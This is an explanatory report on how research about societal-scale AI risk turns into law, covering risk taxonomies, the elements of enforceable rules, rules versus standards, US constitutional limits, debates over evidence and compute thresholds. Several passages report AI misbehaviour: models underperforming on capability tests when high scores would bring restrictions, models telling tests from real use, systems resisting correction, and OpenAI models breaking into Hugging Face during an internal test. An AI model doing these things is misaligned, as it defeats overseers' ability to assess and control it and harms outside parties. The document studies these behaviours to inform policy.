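# How research on societal-scale AI risks becomes law

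## Societal-scale risks and the organisations that study them

A societal-scale risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is a risk of harm to a whole society or to humanity, rather than to particular users or groups. For example, trading programs from several companies could react to one another and crash a stock market, harming people who never used any of them. By contrast, a chatbot that gives one person bad medical advice harms a user. Alan Turing warned about advanced machines in 1951, as did Norbert Wiener in 1960, and for a long time mostly computer scientists studied the subject. In the 2020s a wider set of research organisations began writing proposals for governments, and parts of those proposals are now in statutes, codes and technical standards in the United States, Europe and China.

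Societal harm differs from individual harm in scale. A draft risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology separated harm to individuals from harm to society and from harm to a system such as finance or global supply chains. Critch and Russell (2023) cited this distinction in *TASRA* (short for "a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI") and added that harm to individuals also counts as societal once it is widespread enough, but they gave no number. Legislators have had to pick one, and California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on advanced AI, sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

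### Three ways of sorting the risks

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, both at the University of California, Berkeley, borrowed their method from fault-tree analysis. Safety engineers who use it start from the accident they want to avoid and branch on yes-or-no conditions until the branches cover every way it could happen. Critch and Russell start from societal-scale harm from AI and ask five questions. Is a unified group, such as a company or an army, accountable for the technology? Did that group expect a major effect on society? Did it expect harm? Did it intend harm? Was it acting for a state? The first "no" places the harm in one of the first five types, and five "yes" answers place it in the sixth.

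1. Diffusion of responsibility: no single group is accountable. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than 1 trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage.
2. "Bigger than expected": the makers foresaw no large effect. A company generates artificial hate speech to train a filter, and the collection leaks onto the internet.
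3. "Worse than expected": the makers wanted a large effect and a good one. An email assistant learns that nervous users accept more of its suggestions, and over some years a large part of the population grows distrustful.
4. Wilful indifference: the makers foresee harm as a side effect and carry on. A company's automated testing reveals that it gains users by causing them problems that only its own tools can solve, and managers ignore the employees who complain.
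5. Criminal weaponisation: someone alters the software of a delivery drone so that it carries explosives.
6. State weaponisation: a government uses armed drones for mass killing.

Of these examples, only the flash crash happened. The others are illustrations, several of them short stories in *TASRA*, and are not evidence of how likely such harms are. *TASRA* also acknowledges that it is easy to devise a scheme that covers every case, since sorting harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month would do so. It claims that its own scheme is useful because it directs attention to the people whose conduct a policy might change.

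With Type 1 risks, there may be no one who is accountable for the harm. In the longest of the paper's stories, the "production web", companies adopt software that does managers' work. Automated firms close deals faster than firms with human staff, so they prefer to trade with each other, and the slower firms automate or fail. Eventually mining, construction, freight and manufacturing companies supply one another in a closed loop that needs no human workers or customers. People cannot agree on when to slow down, and by the time the loop is using up farmland and drinking water, they depend on it for their basic needs. All of this could happen without any company breaking a rule. Critch and Russell conclude that auditing individual companies will not be enough and that some institution must eventually monitor computing activity worldwide.

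The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, sorts catastrophic AI risks by cause. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) names four causes. Malicious use covers bioterrorism, propaganda and mass surveillance. An AI race is competition that pushes armies and companies to deploy unsafe systems or hand decisions to them. Organisational risks are accidents and thefts at AI laboratories, which the paper compares to Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Rogue AIs are systems that pursue flawed goals and resist correction. Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024) keeps the same four categories.

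The third classification has the most official standing. After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, governments commissioned a recurring scientific assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*. For its second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies. They make no policy recommendations. Their three categories are malicious use (fraud and other criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons), malfunctions (unreliable systems and loss of control) and systemic risks (effects on jobs and on human autonomy). The report uses "systemic" for risks from widespread use of AI across society and the economy, whereas the EU's AI Act uses it for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, which could include a single model that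 helps build a weapon.

All three schemes include deliberate misuse by criminals and terrorists. War has its own type in *TASRA* and makes up much of the AI race category in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, but Bengio and colleagues give it no chapter. Only Hendrycks and colleagues have a category for organisational accidents, though *TASRA*'s second type includes laboratory leaks. Only Critch and Russell single out indifference, and only Bengio and colleagues give a chapter to the slow weakening of people's judgement through reliance on AI tools. *TASRA* has no separate category for rogue AI, which the other two schemes both list. It treats a system that resists being switched off as a failure of somebody's product, under its third type. This last difference matters a good deal to legislators, because a statute needs a person or company to apply to.

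### Terms that recur in the laws

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Which models qualify changes every few months, so statutes usually define the term by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train the model. Training compute is easy to count but only loosely tied to danger. Bengio and colleagues note that recent gains have come increasingly from refinement after the initial training and from extra computing when the model is used. A count of training operations can miss some of these gains.

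A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a weapon or break into a computer system. Evaluators often split the dangerous task into steps and test each one. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute did this to study whether models could copy themselves to new machines. The two models it tested did well at obtaining computing power, but their results on the other steps were uneven. Models can increasingly tell tests apart from real use, which makes the results less reliable. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions on their deployment. If a legal duty depends on a test result, a dangerous model could therefore score too low to trigger it.

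Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. For this to happen, a system must be able to undermine oversight, tend to do so, and be deployed where it has the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction a plausible result, while others think AI will never have the necessary capabilities. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged from evidence predating December 2025 that current systems lacked these capabilities. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the work, was already less comfortable in Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that early signs of deception and cheating had now appeared in real models.

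Events that summer made the February judgement partly out of date. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI, the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, Bengio said in September that all three conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". He co-chairs the United Nations scientific panel on AI that the article describes. The panel defines loss of control more broadly, as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Because people stopped the Hugging Face attack, it falls short of loss of control under the February definition. It comes much closer under the panel's definition, since one successful stop does not show that people can stop such systems reliably.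 A statute that used the February definition would apply far later than one that used the panel's.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little or no human input. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in the 1960s as a route to losing control. It worries people who design rules because tests, audits and legislation take time, and a developer using it might produce several generations of models before a regulator had finished assessing the first.

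### Who writes the proposals

Academic centres supplied much of the early theory. Critch and Russell wrote *TASRA* at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Evaluators such as METR, in California, and Apollo Research, in London, test models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, so they can offer first-hand evidence. Policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), RAND and the Institute for Law & AI work on what rules should contain. Campaign groups such as ControlAI and PauseAI lobby politicians and the public directly. The Center for AI Safety does both research and advocacy. In 2023 it published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and whose signatories included leading scientists and company executives. Governments have also set up institutes, and the UK's tests models and provides staff for the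 *International AI Safety Report*.

AI developers also write proposals. Companies were already publishing research on risk by 2024, when *The AI risk repository*, a review of existing taxonomies, listed papers from Google DeepMind and Salesforce alongside those from universities. According to thezvi's weekly commentary *AI #197*, by December 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published an essay on five things that AI legislation should contain, and OpenAI had announced that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company. Such offers depend on the companies' goodwill. Earlier that year, Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to stress-test each other's models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*.

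These groups overlap a good deal. Russell is a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report* and Dan Hendrycks reviewed it informally. Researchers from GovAI and Apollo helped write it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers. When several of these bodies recommend the same measure, a legislator should not count that as several independent opinions.

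### What they propose

A threshold determines which models or companies a rule applies to. In April 2023, Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, asked a US Senate committee to require reporting of clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs that use more than 10^27 bit operations (a smaller unit than the FLOP), and models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

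Safety frameworks are policies that developers write for themselves, which usually commit the company to applying a given safeguard if a model reaches a given capability. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, and that a few jurisdictions had begun to make the practice a legal requirement.

In an audit, an internal team or an outsider checks a developer's conduct against a standard. In *TASRA*'s story about the indifferent company, a non-profit auditor gains access but cannot understand the company's testing system. The auditor reports no fault, because no rule requires the company to keep a system that an auditor could understand.

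Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making developers legally liable for damage their systems cause, as a way to reduce malicious use. Liability needs no new regulator, since courts apply it after the harm occurs. It is a weaker deterrent against very large harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

Shutdown powers would let a government order a model switched off, or require a developer to keep the ability to switch it off. Critch and Russell want an institution to assess whether humanity could still halt or redirect an automated economy. The production web illustrates their reason, which is that being able to shut down a system is of little use once people would starve without it.

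Prohibition would use a statute or treaty to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Governments have mostly stayed well short of a ban. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, more than 20 countries signed a letter in which they stated that AI must remain under human control and asked members to explore an international institution to govern it. President Trump told the same gathering that the United States rejected any global scheme of control.

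### Catastrophe and present harm

Some critics think the whole effort has its priorities wrong. They argue that AI already does damage and that talk of catastrophe draws attention and regulation away from it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for one version of this argument, that influential governance agendas can leave out documented social, political, economic and environmental harms.

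In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell count racism, misinformation and election interference among the factors that weaken a civilisation's ability to survive, so on their account the two lists of harms partly overlap. Others reply that humanity responds only to immediate crises and that waiting would be too late. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments in the AI-risk debate, records six speakers who make this complaint about complacency and one who objects that speculation obscures present harm. These counts depend on who happened to speak and are not evidence of who is right.

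*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyses the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. The argument is that such talk feeds hype and investment, gives technology executives a prominent voice, and helps companies keep discussion on the future. The paper considers whether each effect occurs, whether the talk causes it, and whether it distracts anyone from present harms. It argues that several of these links are doubtful. For instance, companies' recent statements show strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage a brand. But the paper acknowledges that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well distract from current harms.

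In an experiment, Hoes and Gilardi found that exposure to existential-risk narratives made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. This is evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that one fear crowds out another. Existential risk could still compete with current harms for legislators' time and funders' money, which are limited whatever the public feels.

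At that level, the *International AI Safety Report* offers the critics some evidence. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. The 2026 edition dropped all four to concentrate on risks at the frontier of capability, and Bengio and colleagues referred readers to the UN panel, among other efforts, for the broader concerns. The panel's report that September focused on AI agents, misalignment and loss of control. The Hugging Face attack was an obvious reason for that choice, and the panel may study other subjects later, but neither its report nor the 2026 edition contained much about AI and discrimination.

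How far the two priorities compete in law depends on the legal instrument. A duty to report incidents or admit auditors can serve both, but a compute threshold or a definition of catastrophe based on deaths and dollar losses cannot. In another of *TASRA*'s stories, employers use a freely available program to predict whether job applicants are likely to be arrested. People it rates as likely to be arrested cannot find work, some of them turn to theft, and the predictions come true. This is societal-scale harm by Critch and Russell's definition, but such a program might need very little computing power to train, and the harm would be hard to fit within the terms of SB 53.

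## What separates a recommendation from an enforceable rule

Researchers often recommend that developers test models for dangerous capabilities before release. No court could enforce that sentence as it stands. It leaves open which developers it covers, what counts as a test or a release, and what happens to a company that skips the test. An enforceable rule settles such points in advance or gives somebody the power to settle them later. It has nine elements:

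1. Legal authority: the body that makes the rule has the power to make it.
2. An addressee: the people or companies who must obey.
3. Defined terms: meanings precise enough for the addressee and a judge to apply.
4. A trigger: the event that brings the duty into effect.
5. A duty: what the addressee must do or avoid.
6. Proof of compliance: records, reports or inspections that reveal whether the addressee did it.
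7. An enforcer: an agency, prosecutor or private claimant who can act on a breach.
8. A sanction: a fine, a court order or the loss of a licence.
9. A route of appeal: a way to challenge the enforcer's decision.

Recommendations usually state a duty and roughly who must meet it, but omit the other elements of an enforceable rule. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies the scholar Mark Bovens's test of accountability, which requires that outsiders can observe the conduct and that a competent body can demand a justification and impose consequences. Rost rated the US Food and Drug Administration's regime for AI medical devices as strong on this test. The agency reviews devices before sale, hears advisory committees and can withdraw a product's authorisation. He rated the voluntary commitments of frontier developers as having the weakest institutional design of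 the six arrangements he compared. These ratings are one analyst's judgement, as he acknowledges.

### Turning a recommendation into a clause

To turn a recommendation such as "developers should test models for dangerous capabilities before release" into law, a drafter first needs a body with the authority to adopt it. A legislature can pass a statute on any subject its constitution allows, but an agency can make only the rules that a statute authorizes. Rules that depend on a presidential order are less durable. The US Department of Commerce proposed reporting duties for models and computing power in response to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) wrote the following month, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, that the proposal might have stalled permanently.

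A rule that applies to "developers" has to specify whether it means the company that trained a model, a company that adapted it, or both. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine regulatory frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes several approaches to deciding who is covered. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have put duties on developers, providers of computing power and auditors, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put them only on developers. The drafter also has to separate frontier developers from students and start-ups, usually with a training-compute threshold. Because compute is only a rough guide to risk, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a study of how specific frontier AI law should be, treats the threshold as an initial filter that identifies who must carry out a fuller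 assessment.

An enforceable rule on "dangerous capabilities" needs to list them. According to CSIS, all the US state bills in its comparison cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, and serious crimes with minimal human control, and most add loss of control. The EU's rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. A longer list covers more harms, but evaluators may have no good test for some of them. It is easier to test whether a model can break into a computer than whether it will distort an election, because a laboratory cannot reproduce the society in which people will use the model.

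The word "release" is harder to define. It clearly covers a public launch, and it might cover access for a few chosen customers. If it excludes internal use, the duty misses some of the risk, since the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test. But a drafter cannot forbid all internal use before testing, because nobody can test a model without running it. The drafter has to exempt evaluation and require the company to contain the model during it. Casper and colleagues avoid the problem in their proposal for a government register of frontier systems, which would apply whether or not the developer planned to deploy a system externally.

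A recommendation to test models doesn't specify how thorough the testing must be, so a company could claim to have complied after an afternoon of questions. Evaluators find more when they give a model tools, adjust its prompts or train it further for the task, a process they call elicitation. If elicitation is poor, a low score is weak evidence of what the model can do. The recommendation also omits what should follow a bad result. A law could require the company to report it, add safeguards or hold the model back, and lawmakers would have to specify which.

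Someone must then decide whether the test was adequate. Developers know the most about their own models, and Schuett and colleagues consider them uniquely placed to elicit the models' capabilities, but developers also profit from a quick release. An independent evaluator has less reason to hurry but may lack access to the model. A regulator has public authority but often too few experts. A court can hear from all of them, but usually only after the damage has occurred. Legislators have gone back and forth on whether to require independent evaluation. CSIS reports that California's legislature amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require developers to retain a third-party evaluator and then removed the requirement, and that New York's legislature did the same with the initial version of RAISE. Illinois kept such a requirement in its SB 315.

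Even a willing evaluator needs enough information to check a company's claims. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders cannot repeat most of the tests behind companies' safety claims. A company may report that outside testers found no increase in weapons risk "above threshold" while keeping the threshold and the test procedure private. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated the model independently. But key sections of the risk assessment were redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety results. Vishwarupe and colleagues chose this example because they considered it the most cooperative disclosure then available.

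A government may enforce a rule by requiring a licence or insurance in advance, or by fining the company and withdrawing the model later. It is difficult to decide whether a company can release a model while it appeals, because allowing release gives companies a reason to appeal, but blocking it costs a company months of sales even if the company was right.

With one choice made at each step, a statute might contain the following clause. The wording and numbers are illustrative.

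An enforceable rule could require a developer that trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations to evaluate it for the capabilities listed in a schedule to the rule. The developer would have to do this before giving anyone outside the company access to the model or using it inside the company for any purpose other than evaluation. It would have to contain the model during evaluation, use methods adequate, given the state of the art, to reveal what the model can do, and keep records that would allow an independent evaluator to repeat the evaluation. It would also have to report the results to a government agency 30 days before allowing that access or use. If the agency found the evaluation inadequate, it could order the developer to repeat it and to suspend access and use until the agency accepted the results. The developer could appeal against the order to a court within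 14 days, but the order would remain in force during the appeal. On the agency's application, a court could fine a developer up to 2 per cent of its annual revenue for failing to evaluate or report, or for disobeying an order.

Many people who would sign the original recommendation would object to this clause. A company that already tests its public models might resist (1)(b), and a civil liberties lawyer might resist (4). Broad support for a recommendation is therefore weak evidence of support for any particular law based on it. The drafter also deliberately left "adequate" undefined.

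### Rules against standards

Legal scholars have long debated whether to fill such gaps in advance. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is set. The government sets a rule's content before people act, as with a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, while a court or agency sets a standard's content afterward, as with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Standards in this sense are unrelated to the technical standards that engineers write.

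Kaplow compares rules and standards by cost. Under a rule, the government works out the right behaviour once, while under a standard each company works it out for itself and a court may do so again. A rule therefore makes more sense for conduct that occurs often. For example, suppose a regulator would spend $10 million designing a test procedure, and each developer would otherwise spend $1 million per model working out what a court would accept. If the other costs are equal, the rule becomes cheaper after the tenth model, provided the procedure is still valid by then.

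Few companies train frontier models, and test methods change quickly, so this reasoning favours an open-ended word like "adequate" for now. The severity of the possible harm favours a more precise rule, because a court might not define adequate testing until after a catastrophe. Subsection (4) compromises by letting the Agency decide what counts as adequate for each model before its release.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) restates that how complex a law should be is a separate question from when its content is decided. Critics often complain that rules catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones. Many of these mistakes happen because the rules are simple. A compute threshold, for example, makes them because it uses a single number. A legislature could combine compute, test scores and the number of users and still fix all three in advance, but the more complex rule would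 take more work to write and to follow. Casper and colleagues defend the simple threshold where the duty is light, because at worst a mistake makes some companies fill in forms the legislature did not mean to require of them.

Schuett and colleagues place open duties, which they call "principles", at one end of a spectrum and detailed rules at the other. Under a principle, the company first decides how to comply, and the regulator then judges the result. They assess each requirement separately and say it should be more specific if people understand the risk and know which behaviour reduces it, and more open if they do not. Whoever has the expertise and can update the text fastest should write the detail.

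Schuett and colleagues apply this method to nine safety practices that the UK government listed in 2023 and reach different answers for different duties. They would keep the testing duty abstract in statutes, regulations and even technical standards, because they regard the evaluation of dangerous capabilities as "more art than science". They would make reporting duties specific straight away, because governments already know roughly what information they want and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. They recommend starting with mandatory principles and close oversight by regulators and third parties, then adding more rules as good practice emerges. They also suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

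The recommendation depends on seven stated assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues concede that anyone who rejects them might prefer more rules. One assumption is that regulators are better at judging a company's safety practices than at writing their own. This is plausible, since judging work is generally easier than producing it. But regulators would need to see those practices, and evidence from Vishwarupe and colleagues suggests that published material would not be enough. Another assumption is that developers' interests diverge from the public's. Schuett and colleagues admit that this could support either principles or rules. A company may abuse the freedom a principle gives it, or it may satisfy the letter of a rule and defeat its purpose, as Volkswagen did when it cheated on diesel emissions tests.

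Schuett and colleagues expect AI law to become more rule-based over time, but nuclear regulation in the United States went the other way. Regulators began with detailed requirements for power plants. From the 1990s they moved towards principles, because the requirements had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and still seemed too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues note that early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry because the US military had developed the technology, whereas AI companies know more than their regulators.

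### Requiring companies to manage their own risks

Some laws require a company to plan but don't prescribe the method or the result. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) studies this approach in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. A food processor, for instance, might have to identify where contamination could enter its production line, set controls there and keep records. The paper contrasts this with technology-based regulation, which prescribes the equipment or technique, and performance-based regulation, which prescribes the outcome.

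Many legislators have chosen to regulate how frontier AI companies manage risk. A law based on outcomes would have little to act on until after a catastrophe, and prescribing a technique is risky while researchers still disagree about which techniques work. Under the management approach, each company writes a safety framework and chooses most of its content. CSIS found four duties in all the frameworks it compared: write a safety framework, assess the risks, reduce them and publish the framework.

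Management-based rules move discretion from the government to the firm, as Coglianese and Lazer observed in an earlier working paper. Regulators still have to intervene at several stages of production, and what counts as "good management" is ambiguous. Coglianese and Nash judged in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can help but are unlikely to be significant or reliable enough to be society's main approach to environmental protection. If management-based rules for pollution need support from other rules, those for AI probably do too, because catastrophic AI risk is harder to measure than pollution.

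### The order of legal force

A recommendation can enter law at several levels. The table lists the main instruments from the weakest to the strongest.

| Instrument | Who adopts it | What usually follows if a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Researchers | Nothing |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies | Bad publicity |
| Guidance | A government agency or institute | No penalty, though a court may use it as evidence of reasonable care |
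| Code | Industry, experts or a regulator | It depends on the statute behind the code |
| Technical standard | A standards body | No penalty, but the company may have to prove compliance with the law in another way |
| Regulation | An agency, under a power in a statute | Fines or orders within the limits of that statute |
| Statute | A legislature | The penalties in the statute |
| Treaty | Governments | Action between governments; companies answer to national law |

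The order is approximate. A treaty is at the top because it can commit several countries at once, but it normally applies to a company only through each country's own law. In the United States, the Constitution ranks above both statutes and treaties. The word "regulation" also causes confusion, because an EU Regulation, such as the AI Act, is legislation that the European Parliament and Council pass, not an agency's rule.

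Each level usually adds detail to the one above. In the EU, a statute may require a company to manage risk, and a harmonised standard may describe how. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that does so is presumed to comply with the statute. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models likewise gets its legal effect from the AI Act.

Voluntary commitments are near the bottom of the table, but some can lead to penalties. Suppose a developer promises on its website not to release any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon unless certain safeguards are in place. It then finds that capability in testing and releases the model without the safeguards. No AI statute required the promise, but the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive trade practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken public promise as one. Under its 1983 policy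 on deception, the FTC considers whether a statement is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and whether it is material (likely to affect their choices). Most states have similar statutes, which their attorneys general enforce.

The FTC has used this power against technology companies for years. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users, and Facebook settled by accepting an order on its future conduct. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the order. In 2024 the FTC brought a case over claims about AI, alleging that DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer.

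Promises about catastrophic risk would be harder to enforce. A company could argue that customers chose the product for its price and abilities and never read the safety framework. A company that writes "we aim to" has promised little. It can also withdraw a commitment before acting against it. If courts punish precise promises, lawyers will advise vaguer ones. The FTC's usual first remedy is an order about future conduct, which would not undo a dangerous release.

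Still, the example shows that the order in the table does not always hold. The promise creates the duty, while a general statute provides the authority, the enforcer and the sanction. A precise promise with an active enforcer can constrain a company more than a vague statute that no agency has the staff to apply.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

Courts can strike down or block a US statute under the Constitution even if it has all nine elements. The first ten amendments originally restrained only the federal government, but most of the protections relevant here now restrain the states too.

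Under the First Amendment, governments have limited power to compel speech, and companies count as speakers. Courts have been fairly lenient about plain product information. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court accepted that a state could make advertisers disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" facts about their services, provided the duty was reasonable and not too burdensome. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), by contrast, a federal appeals court ruled against a California law on social media. The law made companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and the court thought it probably violated the First Amendment. A duty to report a model's score on a named test looks closer to the disclosure in *Zauderer*. A duty to publish an opinion on whether one's own model threatens society looks closer to the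 law in *X Corp.*

A law is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. Courts apply this doctrine most strictly to criminal laws and laws that affect speech. They allow more latitude in business regulation, partly because companies can get advice or ask the regulator what a term means. The doctrine still limits how far a US legislature can rely on principles. A fine for failing to reduce risk "to an acceptable level" would be easier to challenge in court than a fine for disobeying a specific order. Subsection (5) of the illustrative clause therefore requires the Agency to tell a company what was wrong with an inadequate test, and to give it a chance to repeat the test, before the company can be punished.

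Due process also requires fair procedure, normally including notice and a chance to respond, before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest. In an emergency, the hearing can come after the government acts. An order to delay a model's release would raise this issue, and more so an order to shut down a model already in use.

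State laws face a territorial limit too. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or excessively burden interstate trade. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, although nearly all the farms were in other states. By the same reasoning, California can probably set conditions for models that companies offer to Californians, wherever the models are trained. The state would have a weaker case for regulating a model that a Texas company trained and used only in Texas.

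Congress can make state AI laws unenforceable by preempting them. It considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation in 2025 and dropped it. As CSIS recounts, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. The order can put pressure on states, but it does not repeal their laws.

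### How much evidence should come first

Even a well-drafted, constitutional rule can be a bad idea. In the 2024 online paper *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses should "meet a high evidentiary standard". They proposed four milestones, including a taxonomy of risks and research into marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools.

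There are good reasons to wait for evidence. Rules about poorly understood risks may impose costs on companies without reducing those risks, and early rules can be hard to remove. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider estimates of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI meaningless, because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, would keep the existing regulatory regime until the marginal risks are clear.

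Casper and colleagues reply that a demand for evidence can prevent anyone from collecting it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can readily train a model not to express crude prejudice, but subtler bias remains in its associations. Past success can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before the launch that destroyed it, and those flights made it easier for engineers to neglect warnings.

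The law can discourage companies from recording danger. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that an opposing lawyer may show a jury an engineer's email reporting a design fault. Unless a statute requires a company to document risks, the company may be safer in court if it never writes them down.

Casper and colleagues' historical argument is more contentious. They set recent quotations about AI beside ones from the debates over tobacco and fossil fuels, in which industry interests called for more research to delay regulation. The resemblance shows that people can misuse a call for evidence, but not that they are doing so in the AI debate, and the comparison draws on cases in which the warnings proved correct. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the seventeen authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose. That is a fair criticism of the disclosure,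 but it does not affect the argument about evidence.

In their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because registers, risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers would supply the missing evidence. They list fifteen such measures. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine, and the United States and the United Kingdom had each adopted one, a government institute to study AI. Several US states have since passed laws on frontier models.

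Critics object that these duties are burdensome and would lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to do much of the work, and that if the information persuades a legislature to go further, democracy is working as it should. They call the cost of unnecessary registration "practically negligible" without estimating it. Registration is probably cheap, but a full independent risk assessment may not be.

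Bommasani's later work narrows the disagreement. In 2025 the same seventeen researchers and three others argued in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in *Science*, that policy should help generate scientific evidence as well as rely on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, defines evidence broadly to include modelling, simulation, historical comparison and adversarial testing as well as observed harm. It also favours public disclosure, third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, all among the fifteen measures. It takes no position on any particular bill.

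*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may entrench bad policy and late action may leave society exposed. It presents SB 53, which California had enacted by November 2026, as a way to ease this dilemma by having companies disclose their practices and public bodies check the claims. The paper also reports that some previously hypothetical risks had been documented, since models had exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. These incidents weaken the claim that the danger is purely speculative, but they are better evidence for rules on cybersecurity and containment than for rules on biological weapons.

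Both sides can therefore support a duty to report test results. They are more likely to disagree about a power to stop a release, because that power makes testing more than a matter of process. Casper and colleagues criticise the four milestones as unworkably vague, but they do not specify how much evidence would justify a substantive rule either. A legislature persuaded by their argument could pass subsection (3) of the illustrative clause at once. It would need a further argument for subsection (4), because that subsection lets the Agency keep a model off the market.

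## Compute thresholds and chip location checks

A law that requires developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities has to specify which models it covers before anyone has tested them. Training compute is useful for this because developers plan it in advance and can estimate it with simple arithmetic. It also requires specialised chips, which a government can count and perhaps trace. Researchers have therefore proposed compute thresholds for these laws, and location checks to test whether exported chips are still in the country they were sold to.

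### How the numbers entered law

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers of the most capable models meet safety standards, register with a government and perhaps hold licences. Its 24 authors, who included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, left the legal definition of those models to an appendix. They conceded that nobody could reliably tell in advance whether a planned model would be dangerous, and they made no firm recommendation. One option was to regulate any broadly capable model trained with more than a set amount of computing, such as 10^26 operations. They estimated that this much computing would cost around $100 million, so a developer that could pay for it could probably also pay to comply. They also suggested exempting all models below the threshold at first, so that academics and small companies would know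 immediately that the rules did not apply to them.

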